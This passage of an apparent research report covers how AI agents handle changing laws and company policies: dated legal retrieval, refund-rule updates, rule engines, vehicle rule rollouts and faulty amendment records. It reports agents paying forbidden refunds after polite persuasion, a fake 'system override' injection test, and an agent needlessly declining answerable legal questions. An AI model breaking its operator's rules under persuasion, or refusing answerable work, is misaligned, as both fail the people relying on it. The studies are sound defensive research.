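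LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 at reciting an article as it stood on a given date. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3 from memory, and the best rival search agent scored 54.0. The rivals couldn't use the dated store, so most of this lead probably came from the store rather than the training. On questions that required analysing a case, LegalSearch-R1 got 46% right, and several larger models did better without searching.

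In one test case, a couple left three conflicting wills: a handwritten one from 2001, a notarised one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004. Both died in 2004. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, a recording could not override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code the latest will prevails. LegalSearch-R1 correctly chose the notarised will, while the other agents applied the Code. Fan and colleagues credit the date filter. However, their printed log shows that the store returned articles of the Code alongside the old law, so the agent seems to have chosen correctly even though the filter let the Code through.

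### Four ways to update what a model knows

**Retraining** puts the new text into the model itself. Wang, Su and colleagues (*LeKUBE*, 2024) had annotators from law schools write 180 fictional amendments to Chinese statutes, then tried several ways of teaching the amendments to four models. After full retraining on the new text, three models could recite 77 to 94% of the changed articles word for word. But they correctly answered only 40 to 44% of the questions about applying those articles, up from 37 to 42% before retraining. The fourth model could recite almost none of the articles, and its score on the application questions fell from 27% to zero.

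**Editing stored facts** means finding the numbers inside a model that encode a fact and changing only those. In the same tests, one editing method left three of the four models unable to answer the questions at all, and another changed almost nothing. Researchers designed these methods for short facts, such as a person's employer, and legal articles are much longer.

The models applied amendments best when Wang and colleagues gave them the correct new article, scoring 44 to 64%. Ordinary retrieval did little better than no update, perhaps because the collection contained both versions of every article and nothing filtered them by date. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might learn more from retraining. The developer would still have to retrain after every amendment and make sure the model didn't forget the old rule.

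**Open web search** needs no maintenance, and a new rule becomes available as soon as someone writes about it. The German results show its limits, particularly for older law.

**Dated retrieval**, a search that returns the version of the law for a given date, has the best results so far. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 209 questions about past French tax law. On average, the models got 3.0% right unaided, 2.7% when given the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with dated retrieval. The first two figures are low because the researchers dropped questions that any of the models could answer from memory and nearly all those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% figure is more informative, since even the weakest model reached 95%. French scores were higher than German ones, probably because each French question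 asked for a single number and most named the article to look up.

| Method | When an amendment reaches the answers | What happens to the old rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | When the developer releases a new model | The model may forget it | The model can recite the rule but not apply it |
| Editing stored facts | After each edit | The edit overwrites it | It can damage the rest of the model |
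| Open web search | When someone publishes a page about it | It becomes hard to find | Results mix versions and favour current law |
| Dated retrieval | When someone adds the new version | It stays, with its dates | It needs a complete archive and the right date |

An agent that has to be right about both new and old law should use dated retrieval. Web search is still useful for noticing amendments and finding commentary on them.

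### From the date to the answer

The agent first has to find the as-of date. In the German tests, a simple text pattern was enough because every question stated the date. Real users often leave it out or mention several. For the tenant, the as-of date is 20 February 2025, when the email went out, not the day the lease began or the day someone asks the question. If the user hasn't given the as-of date, the agent should ask for it.

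A case can also have more than one as-of date. Under the Chinese rules, the Civil Code governs contract performance from 2021 onward, even if the parties made the contract earlier. The Code can also apply to earlier events if the old law had no relevant rule or if the new one better protects people's rights. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that filtering by date alone can't settle these cases, because someone must first decide which date counts.

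Next, before any search by meaning, the software should remove every version not in force on that date, including future law. The French archive already contains tax provisions that take effect as late as 2031, and an agent could easily mistake one for the current text. The archive should also store each section's versions separately. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that if an archive keeps only whole statutes, a search returns near-duplicates that hide which section changed.

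The agent then has to look for transitional provisions, which are easy to miss because they are often in a different statute. The act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form required for long commercial leases, according to Mieterbund (2025), the German tenants' association. Arnold (2024), in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*, explains that the new form applies in full to older leases only from 2 January 2026. That rule is in the Introductory Act to the Civil Code, not in the section on leases. An agent asked about a 2020 lease as of July 2025 would retrieve the section's new wording, which was in force, and could still give the wrong answer. Whoever maintains the archive should link each amended section to its transitional rule so that the agent always retrieves both.

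The way the software labels retrieved text also affects whether a model applies the current law. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or law had reversed, 100 of them legal. They gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without them. When given one such document per question, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. In a separate test of two Qwen and two Llama models, giving the dates made little difference. When the text stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Each retrieved section should therefore include a sentence such as "in force until 31 December 2024, then replaced".

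Ahmed and colleagues also found that telling a model to follow its documents made an outdated document more harmful. In one comparison, the instruction raised the share of a Qwen model's correct answers that were overturned from 37% to 75%. Developers who use retrieval often give this instruction because they want the documents to override what the model learned in training, but it is safe only if the filter removes outdated documents.

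Finally, the agent should either answer and cite the version it used, or decline. It should decline if the decisive date is still unknown, if no version was in force on that date, or if the archive was last updated before it. But an agent can also decline too often. When ChatGPT-5.2 received passages chosen by similarity, it declined to answer 20 of the 84 German questions about several provisions, although the lawyers had confirmed that every question had an answer.

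For the tenant's email, the software would fetch section 574b as it stood on 20 February 2025, the definition of text form in section 126b, and any transitional rule for objections. The agent could then reply that the objection was valid in form, and add that an email would not have been enough before 1 January 2025. The tenant could use that date to check whether the agent had used the right version.

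### Some countries have no official dated archive

All of this depends on someone keeping old versions of the law. France does this well through its official Légifrance service, which gives software the complete history of each article, with start and end dates. Cymbler and colleagues used it to collect 32,436 versions of tax provisions, including 94 versions of a single article on tax-exempt income.

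Germany has no public, legally authoritative archive of past consolidated texts that software can read, according to Prior and colleagues, who relied on buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions. Cymbler and colleagues list a German government site as a source of versioned law, but Prior's team needed such a source and still used the private one. A developer in Germany has to either trust a volunteer or commercial archive, or merge the amendments and check the result for errors.

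A missing amendment is especially dangerous in a dated archive, because the old version then has no end date and passes the filter as current law. Having a second model check the citations may not help, since Shah and colleagues found that gaps in an amendment record can mislead the checker too. The archive should record the date up to which someone has compared each statute with the official gazette, and the agent should treat the statute's text as unconfirmed for any later as-of date. Governments could remove much of this work by publishing every version of their statutes with its dates, as France does. This would be much cheaper than turning the statutes into code and would also help human lawyers.

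## Changing an organisation's own rules for agents at work

A company that changes its refund policy both makes the rule and operates the agent that must follow it, so it knows about the change before anyone else and can choose an effective date that suits its systems. But it has often copied the old rule into several places, and the agent may have made more copies while working.

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The shop cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14 for purchases made on or after 1 October 2026, and earlier purchases keep the 30 days. The as-of date is therefore the day of purchase, and the agent needs both limits until 30 October, when the last 30-day period ends. Four cases test whether it has them:

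| Bought | Refund requested | Days | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 30 October | 30 | Pay |
| 30 September | 31 October | 31 | Refuse |
| 1 October | 15 October | 14 | Pay |
| 1 October | 16 October | 15 | Refuse |

An agent with only the new limit gets the first case wrong. From 1 October it turns away valid requests, starting with customers who bought between 1 and 16 September. An agent with only the old limit gets the last case wrong, but it makes no mistakes until 16 October, because until then no purchase under the new rule is more than 14 days old. Two weeks without complaints therefore don't show that the update worked. The shop should run the four cases on test orders, with a simulated date, before October begins.

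The shop could instead apply the 14-day limit to every request from 1 October. This is easier to program, but a customer who bought on 10 September and expected to have until 10 October to get a refund would lose that right on 1 October. Either way, the policy has to specify which date determines the limit, or the agent will have to guess.

### Where the old rule can survive

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that researchers had paid more attention to how agents store and retrieve this information than to how anyone corrects or removes it. For the refund limit, the shop has at least six places to check:

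| Place | What replaces the old rule | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation | A new version with both limits and their dates; open conversations need it too | Log the prompt version for each conversation and run the four cases |
| Cached document, such as a stored help page | The new page, with an end date on the old one, and a rebuilt search index | Search the live index for the refund policy and read what comes back |
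| The agent's memory | A dated correction; delete notes and summaries that give the old limit as current | Ask a question that wrongly assumes 30 days for a new purchase |
| Learned routine, a procedure the agent saved after it worked | A version that looks up the limit instead of containing the number | Run the routine itself on the four cases |
| Instructions to a sub-agent, which does part of the work | New instructions that point to the shared policy | Have the sub-agent report which policy version it used |
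| Task already half done | A decision to finish under the old rule or check again | List all open tasks at the changeover and account for each |

An outdated rule is harder to remove from an agent's memory than from a help page because the agent may have summarised the same note several times. Ding and colleagues warn that information from a deleted record can remain in material derived from it, and that an old summary can override newer evidence if the search ranks it higher.

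An agent may not follow a new rule even when the rule is retrieved from its memory. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the software retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios, also found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the updated one. The models were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. A customer who writes "I'm on day 20, so I still have ten days left" is making that kind of assumption.

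The test also has to allow legitimate uses of the old rule. *PACMI* (2026) scores whether an agent reuses stale memories, but doesn't penalise it for citing an old fact when asked about the past. The shop's test needs the same exception, since "30 days" is the right answer for a September purchase.

Rules in learned routines can be harder to find because everyone may have forgotten they are there. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, describe a hypothetical reimbursement agent whose saved reporting routine includes a rule about how long to keep data. After the rule changes, the agent repairs a failed connection but keeps using the old retention period. A test that checks only whether the connection works again would pass this agent. An agent without the saved routine would have stopped with an error.

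How an agent should handle half-finished tasks depends on the policy. If a customer asks for a refund on day 14 and the warehouse takes five days to confirm the return, the agent should still pay, so it has to store the request date. If the company lowers the amount an agent may spend without a manager's approval, a prepared but unsent order should normally go through the new check. If a new privacy rule forbids sharing certain data, the agent should stop any export of that data already under way. Some steps can't just be stopped partway, so the developer needs to give each one an action that reverses it, such as cancelling a shipment.

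Deleting an old rule without replacing it can make matters worse. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) removed the sentence that named the team responsible for a certain type of request. The agents should then have left the team field alone or asked a person. But agents built by six of the seven models failed every such ticket because they sent the request to a team named only in a retired note.

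### Rewriting the agent's notes or adding to them

*Context2Agent Bench* is the closest available test of a company changing the policies that a working agent must follow. In its largest part, a coding model reads more than 10,000 documents and chats from a fictional airline, builds a customer support agent, and then updates the agent through five rounds of policy changes. Six coding models each built six designs, and every finished agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A program checked whether each ticket ended with the right refund, label or other outcome.

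Some designs kept the airline's rules in their original documents, while others rewrote them as short linked notes, a graph of facts or a set of prompts. The agents either searched an index, which returned short passages, or looked through the files with simple commands.

| How the agent stores and finds rules | Tickets passed, new rules | Tickets passed, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59% | 55% |
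| Rewritten notes, file commands | 57% | 51% |
| Rewritten prompts, no search | 57% | 51% |
| Original documents, file commands | 56% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 46% |
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 34% |

The two designs that kept the original documents lost 11 and 13 points on changed rules, while the others lost 3 to 6. A folder of originals keeps both versions of a rule, whereas a rewritten note replaces the old one. Part of each drop may be because changed-rule tickets are harder, but that can't explain why some designs lost so much more than others on the same tickets. Devanathan and colleagues built each combination only once, so small differences between designs mean little.

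A few outdated versions did little harm. On one hotel refund ticket, agents holding three or four of them passed all 14 attempts. But when agents had every rule they needed for a ticket, the pass rate still fell from about 70% to about 33% once six or more outdated versions had built up. Most companies will change a policy several times, so skipping the clean-up gets riskier with each change.

However, the shop can't delete its old limit on 1 October. It should rewrite the note as one dated rule with two branches, and remove the 30-day branch from the working notes once it is no longer needed. The shop can keep the old text in an archive for disputes, using the kind of date-filtered retrieval that works for statutes.

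### Three places to keep the rule

The shop can put the refund limit in the text it gives the model, in a policy given to a separate classifier, or in a rule engine. The classifier is a second model that takes the current policy and the proposed action and outputs "allow" or "refuse". A rule engine is ordinary code that checks each tool call (a request from the agent to another program, such as the payment system).

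| | Text given to the model | Classifier that reads the policy | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | Immediate for new conversations; open ones may keep the old text | Immediate once the shared policy changes, if nothing caches it | Immediate for a number; slower for a condition that needs new code or data |
| What it can express | Anything in prose, including tone and judgement | Most rules about an action, including vague ones | Amounts, dates, permissions and required steps |
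| Typical failure | The model has the rule but doesn't follow it | It misreads the policy or decides similar cases differently | Someone encodes the rule wrongly, or an action bypasses the check |

Writing a rule into an agent's prompt is a weak way to stop it from making a payment. Devanathan and colleagues had customers politely ask for refunds or credits they weren't entitled to, for instance by asking the agent to skip the usual steps. About nine in ten agents paid, even when they had been given the rule that forbade it. No agent paid when a ticket contained a fake "system override" command, so resistance to obvious attacks is little evidence that an agent will resist ordinary persuasion. Most of the few agents that refused the polite requests had step-by-step checklists of conditions.

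In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how much a rule engine could enforce. They examined 126 requirements for an airline and other customer services, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly all with simple checks. The requirements that code could not enforce included rules about tone, and rules that require interpreting the conversation, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks".

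When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The rule engine cut this to zero, but only because it blocks every call that fails the checks used for scoring, so the change in task success rate is more informative. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36% to 48% and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, though neither gain was statistically significant. On the in-car tasks, GPT-5's rose from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant gain. Blocking bad calls therefore didn't stop these agents from doing their work, perhaps because they could see from the error message what to fix. Even without the engine, newer models would probably break fewer rules.

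For the refund limit, the check is short:

```python
def refund_allowed(bought, requested):
    limit = 30 if bought < date(2026, 10, 1) else 14
    return 0 <= (requested - bought).days <= limit
```

The code should take both dates from the shop's records, since customers misremember and models make arithmetic errors. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, agents passed less than half as often as usual when customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. Many agents had already acted on the wrong detail by then.

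Turning a whole policy into code takes more work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) converts the enforceable parts of three customer service policies into 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules are written in 583 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Software drafted them and people corrected them. Two of the finished rules were stricter than the written policy, so even careful conversion can change what a policy requires.

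There is less direct evidence about classifiers. The closest comes from *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which compares the VEPA system, which updates formal rules, with two systems in which a language model reads written safety notes before allowing or refusing an action. VEPA scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, and the other two scored 0.78 and 0.80. The notes came from past feedback, so a classifier reading a clear company policy might do better.

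A rule engine should enforce the refund limit, because the limit is exact and a wrong payment costs money. The engine has to cover every tool that can move money, or the agent may grant a refused refund as store credit. The agent also needs the limit in its prompt, because the engine doesn't check what the agent tells customers. An agent with an old prompt could promise a refund that the engine then blocks, and a court may hold the shop to that promise. The shop should generate both the prompt text and the engine's setting from one policy record. A classifier is more useful for exceptions such as "unless the customer was in hospital", with a person reviewing the doubtful cases.

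### Agents that learn rules from feedback

Some researchers want agents to correct their own understanding of a policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses written policies that don't match what the company wants. For example, an airline's policy offers compensation for a delay only if the passenger also wants to change or cancel the flight, although the airline intends to compensate eligible passengers either way.

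PolicyBank keeps a note for each action the agent can take, with the conditions for taking it. After each task, a trusted developer marks the result right or wrong and explains what should have happened, and a second model revises the notes. Choi and colleagues then tested the agent on variations of the same task, 21 for an airline and 9 for a shop.

On the airline variations, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without PolicyBank, 74% with it, and 90% when people wrote the corrected policy themselves. PolicyBank therefore closed 82% of the gap between no correction and a human one, which matches the headline figure. When success meant getting a task right four times out of four, Gemini 3 Pro reached 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human correction. This stricter measure matters more to a company that wants to give every customer the same answer.

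Most of the improvement came from the explanations. When the agent was told only "right" or "wrong", its success rate was 31%, and no task succeeded in all four attempts. The agent also applied one correction too broadly at first. After learning that travel insurance covered more than illness and weather, it approved a cancellation that was still ineligible, and it needed another round of feedback to learn the limit.

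PolicyBank's score measures how well an agent learns, during testing before release, what a badly worded policy was meant to say, not how well a deployed agent switches rules on a set date. If the developer already knows the new refund limit, writing it down is simpler and more reliable than teaching it to the agent through examples.

VEPA learns from labelled decisions while the agent is in use. A language model proposes changes to a set of formal rules, and a program rejects any that have an invalid form or contradict another rule. The program doesn't check whether a rule is what the company wants, so a well-formed 41-day refund limit would pass if it contradicted no other rule.

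VEPA guards against bad rules by activating a new one only after enough labelled cases support it. It needs 13 if no cases contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. This protects against occasional wrong labels, but it would slow down a genuine change of policy. Suppose VEPA proposed a rule refusing refunds after 14 days, whatever the purchase date. Every past refund approved between days 15 and 30 would count against the rule, and ten of them would raise the requirement to roughly 200 supporting cases.

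VEPA's score of 0.86 covers only actions for which it had an active rule. In separate tests on three sets of recorded agent actions, its rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions by the end. It also overturned fewer previously correct decisions, 3.8% compared with 7.5% and 8.5% for the two systems that used written notes. The recordings concern dangers such as data theft and unsafe commands. The tests didn't introduce a new policy partway through, so the results show that VEPA can add rules without overturning many correct decisions, but not how quickly it would adopt a new refund limit.

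### When nobody announces the change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a rule has changed. In each of 256 episodes, an agent sees a series of cases described by numbers and picks one of four actions for each. It must work out the hidden rule for the best action, and may try invented cases first. Partway through, the benchmark replaces one of the factors that matter and reverses the effect of another, without telling the agent.

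The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. When the researchers removed the unannounced changes, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved the most, by 14.7 points.

The average understates the drop right after the rule changes, because it includes cases from before the change and weak models that never learned the first rule. The six models that had learned something lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change.

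These agents had no written policy to consult, so the scores don't predict how well they would follow an announced change. They do show that a company can't rely on an agent to notice an unannounced one. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, similarly found that agents working through a computer's command line often came across evidence that something had changed but didn't identify the cause or revise their approach.

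### Inferring a new rule or waiting for a signed instruction

The argument for letting agents infer rules is that written policies are often wrong or out of date. Staff may have stopped enforcing a rule months before anyone edits the document, and an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day may be the first to notice. An agent that accepts only formal instructions will repeat the same mistake until someone issues a new one. PolicyBank shows that agents can learn what a company meant by its policies when a trusted person explains the agents' errors.

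But an agent that learns from experience always learns a new rule late, because it first needs cases decided under that rule. An instruction can arrive before the rule takes effect, so that the agent is never out of date. It can also state that September purchases keep 30 days, which the agent might otherwise learn only after wrongly refusing several customers.

Outsiders can also change the rules an agent infers. If the agent treats repeated exceptions as evidence of a new policy, customers who talk it into late refunds also teach it to approve more of them. An auditor would struggle to say who approved a rule learned this way, or when. Ding and colleagues describe research in which routine conversations gradually weakened an agent's habit of asking for confirmation.

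An instruction with a valid signature can still contain a typing error, such as 41 days instead of 14. The instruction should therefore include the effective date, the purchases it covers and the version it replaces, and a second person should approve it. It should reach the agent's software through a separate channel, so that text in a customer's message or a retrieved document can't pass for a policy change.

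Only the signed instruction should change what an agent may do about refunds, approvals and privacy. The agent can still use what it learns from experience as a warning. If the payment system starts rejecting refunds on day 20, or staff keep reversing the agent's decisions, it should report the pattern, propose a corrected rule and pass the affected cases to a person. It shouldn't switch to the stricter rule in the meantime, because a customer who bought in September would lose a refund the shop still owes.

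## Testing a rule change and noticing when it has failed

An agent can receive a correct, signed instruction early and still process it incorrectly. The software might read the start date in the wrong time zone or apply the new rule to the wrong street. The operator needs to find such errors before the effective date, because after that any of them can cause the agent to violate the law.

### Putting a rule change into service

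The operator first lists every behaviour that depends on the rule. Suppose the limit on Mill Road falls from 40 to 30 mph on 1 July. A vehicle's top speed there has to change. The route planner also uses the limit to estimate journey times, and a car pulling out of a side street may use it to predict how fast other traffic will approach. That prediction shouldn't drop to 30 on 1 July, because many human drivers will probably keep driving at 40 for a while.

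The operator then writes test cases just before and just after the effective date and runs them with a simulated clock:

| Simulated situation | Right behaviour | Error the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| On Mill Road at 23:59 on 30 June | Apply 40 | The vehicle applies the new limit as soon as it arrives |
| On Mill Road at 00:01 on 1 July | Apply 30 | The vehicle never switches |
| Enters Mill Road at 23:59:40 on 30 June | Slow to 30 by midnight | The vehicle looks up the limit only when it enters a road |
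| On Mill Road at 23:30 Universal Time on 30 June | Apply 30, because it is 00:30 in Britain | The software ignores British Summer Time |
| Just past the river bridge at 00:01 on 1 July | Apply the same limit as before | The new limit extends too far |

The third case is easy to overlook. A car travelling at 40 mph takes about 44 seconds to drive the 780 metres of Mill Road, so one that enters 20 seconds before midnight is still there when the limit falls. It needs about five seconds of gentle braking to slow to 30 mph.

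Old cases that must not change need testing too. In the earlier example, the fleet made two million trips in 25 days, and 10,000 of them used Mill Road. The operator can replay all two million with a July date, once under the old rules and once under the new ones, and list the trips on which the limits differ. If the release changes only Mill Road's limit, the list should contain exactly 10,000 trips. A count of 10,300 would mean that the new limit also applied to another road, and 5,000 might mean that it covered only one direction of travel.

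Software companies usually release an update in stages, starting with a few machines and continuing if nothing goes wrong. With a rule change, the operator has to complete every stage before the effective date, or the vehicles that haven't yet been updated will break the law. Suppose 1% of the fleet gets the file first, another 10% three days later and the rest four days after that, and installation then takes 14 days. The rollout takes 21 days in total, so it must start by 10 June. If the council sends its data when it makes the order on 1 June, the operator has nine days for testing.

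The early stages can show that the file installs properly, but the new limit stays inactive until 1 July, when the whole fleet switches at once. Only the tests with a simulated clock can show in advance how the vehicles will behave then.

Operators usually fix a bad release by returning to the previous version, but after 1 July that version contains an unlawful limit. They should therefore keep the rules in a separate file from the driving software, so that they can reverse a software change without bringing back the old limit. If the rules file is faulty, they can keep vehicles off Mill Road until they correct it.

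To confirm installation, each vehicle should report the version it is applying, not the latest one it has downloaded. The operator can also check which limit the vehicle's software would use on Mill Road at 00:01 on 1 July. This catches a file that has the right version number but the wrong contents. If a vehicle doesn't reply, the operator should treat it as not updated.

The last step is to define what an agent does when the update is missing. An expiry date on the stored rules covers changes that the operator doesn't know about. For a known change, the operator can send a short list of required versions and dates separately from the update. A car that starts a trip on 1 July without the required version can then avoid Mill Road. A refund agent without the current policy should accept the customer's request, record its date and leave the decision to a person.

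### When a vehicle update needs fresh approval

UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it as part of type approval. In the European Union, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing updates, certified for up to three years. Before each release, they must identify the vehicles that will receive the update, check that it is compatible with them, and record whether it affects any system that officials have approved.

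If an update doesn't affect an approved system, the manufacturer can release it without going back to the authority that granted the approval. If the update changes the technical performance or the documents that the approval is based on, the manufacturer has to notify the authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies, or require further tests before extending the approval. A big enough change may need a new approval.

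The regulation's definition of software includes data, so the manufacturer has to assess map updates too. But an update that lowers one road's limit from 40 to 30 doesn't change how the approved system responds to limits, so it shouldn't normally need fresh approval. An update to follow a new law about how to drive is more likely to need it.

Suppose a parliament gives 90 days' notice that vehicles must leave 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist, and a fleet's approved software leaves only one metre. Changing and testing the software takes 60 days and installing it takes 14, so the fleet would be ready 16 days early. If the approval authority needs another 60 days to test the change and extend the approval, the whole process takes 134 days, and the fleet won't be ready until 44 days after the rule takes effect.

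Skipping the approval would be risky. A car that leaves cyclists more room may move further into the oncoming lane, and somebody independent should check how it does that. A better way to shorten the delay is to seek approval in advance for a range of passing distances, say from one to two metres. If the authority accepts the whole range, the manufacturer could change the setting when the law changes.

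Regulation 156 also gives approved software an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer must update this number when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. An ordinary map update doesn't change it, so operators need a separate version number for the road rules. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Restoring the previous version can bring back the old rule, so the operator has to count that car as not updated.

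### Speed cameras out of step with their signs

For at least four years, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, had cameras that sometimes applied the wrong speed limit. The cameras are not autonomous agents; they send evidence to the police, who examine it and decide whether to prosecute, according to the government guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But like a self-driving car, each camera must switch to a new limit at the right moment, and on these roads the limit changes with the traffic.

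Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* reports a delay of around ten seconds between the signs changing and the cameras updating. If the limit rises from 40 to 60 mph at noon and the camera updates ten seconds late, a driver who passes at 55 mph five seconds after noon is obeying the sign, but the camera records the car as 15 mph over the limit.

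In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a parliamentary statement of 16 December 2025, the minister Lightwood described two kinds of error. Some drivers had too little time to respond to a change in the limit, presumably a reduction. The cameras caught others after the limit had already changed, which fits an increase. Lightwood gave no separate figures for the two.

A camera that switches to a new speed limit after the sign does can explain only the errors that follow a rise in the limit. When the limit falls, a late camera keeps enforcing the higher limit and gives drivers extra time. To catch drivers too soon after a fall, the camera would have to switch before the sign or fail to allow for the time they need to slow down. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, traces the problem to a ten-second grace period that should stop the cameras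 from activating after a change in either direction.

The upgrade that introduced the fault began in 2019. According to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that camera technology is checked and audited, and that this fault came from the interaction of two systems. A test of the camera alone, at a fixed limit, would therefore have missed it. To catch it, the testers needed to change the sign and drive a car past within a few seconds.

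The fault was discovered after someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5. National Highways told the Department for Transport about it on 10 September 2025, and ministers learned on 13 October that it was a national problem. On 17 October, National Highways told its supplier to stop sending data from the variable speed cameras to the police. It announced the fault to the public in December.

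National Highways had found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly six million on the affected cameras. That is about 0.04%, or an average of 17 for each of the 154 cameras. A monitor that tracked the overall error rate would probably have missed the fault. A check that compared the camera's limit with the sign's for every activation within 20 seconds of a change would have been much more likely to reveal it.

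According to Lightwood, the National Police Chiefs' Council told affected forces to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. Irwin Mitchell reports that more than 36,000 drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled. Most of those drivers had presumably been speeding, since they outnumbered the wrong activations by nearly 14 to 1.

The company had also missed earlier warnings. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) set the terms for an inquiry by Tracey Westall, one of the department's non-executive directors. Its scope included how the company checked its suppliers' testing. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, a blog post highly critical of National Highways, quotes the finished review. The review found that the company first heard of an issue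 in January 2025 but made incorrect assumptions about its cause and scale, and that limited use of data delayed the response. The cameras kept sending evidence for nine months after the company first heard of the issue.

As of late November 2026, there was no sign that a permanent repair was in service. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a data check to prevent further wrongful prosecutions. Highways News described this as a temporary fix that gave police extra data to filter out the faulty records. Lightwood said at the time that the Home Office had approved a solution. Ten months later, the roads minister Justin Madders said a solution was still "undergoing thorough testing" (quoted in Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*).

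On 17 November, Madders told Parliament that testing had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. Ames reports that the Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, and that National Highways began ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that the decision took 154 cameras out of use. Withdrawing the cameras prevented more wrongful prosecutions, but they had held official approval throughout the years when the fault went unnoticed.

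### Checkers that trust an incomplete record

Unlike the driver on the M5, who had reason to doubt the camera, a tenant who receives legal advice based on a repealed section may not know that anything is wrong. Developers can add a second language model to check whether the documents an answer cites are still in force, and give it an amendment record that lists which document replaced which.

In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that record has gaps. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, because the publisher keeps an index of the replacements. Each question asked which document specified a particular technology on a given date, and the checker assessed an answer that cited one such document. The checker saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard, but no sentence announcing the replacement.

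With a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 outdated citations, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them too. The researchers then removed half the links at random, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations that each model caught among those 24:

| Model | Texts only | With faulty record | Faulty record, labelled an unverified note | Faulty record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
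|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

On these 24 citations, every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record at all. In most of the missed cases, the model approved the answer without objecting. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different random half of the links. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. Gemini caught 6 and Gemma still caught none.

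The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing a standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these when it had only the texts, none when it also had the faulty record, and 8 again when the warning was added. The warning seems to have made the model disregard the record even where it was right.

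Giving the models a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts mainly helped Gemini, which used it for 14 of the 24 citations. No other model used it more than three times.

A developer testing a checker should copy one of the researchers' controls. For each outdated citation, they also asked about a date before the replacement existed, when citing the old standard was correct. The four models passed nearly all of these cases. But in an earlier pilot, a different open model objected to almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have scored very well on a test that counted only the errors it caught.

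These results come from one collection, where one whole document replaced another. Amendments that change a single sentence of a statute may be harder to detect. Newer models may handle a faulty record better, but a developer should test that before relying on them.

Until then, it is safer to keep the two checks separate. A lookup in the faulty record finds the 24 replacements it still lists, and Gemini, reading only the texts, finds 23 of the other 24. Together they catch 47 of the 48, compared with 25 when Gemini is given the faulty record. A person then has to review the 29 answers that Gemini rejects but the record supports, 23 of which are real errors. In ordinary use, outdated citations should be rarer than in this test, so a larger share of the reviewer's time will go to false alarms.

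### Measuring whether agents are current

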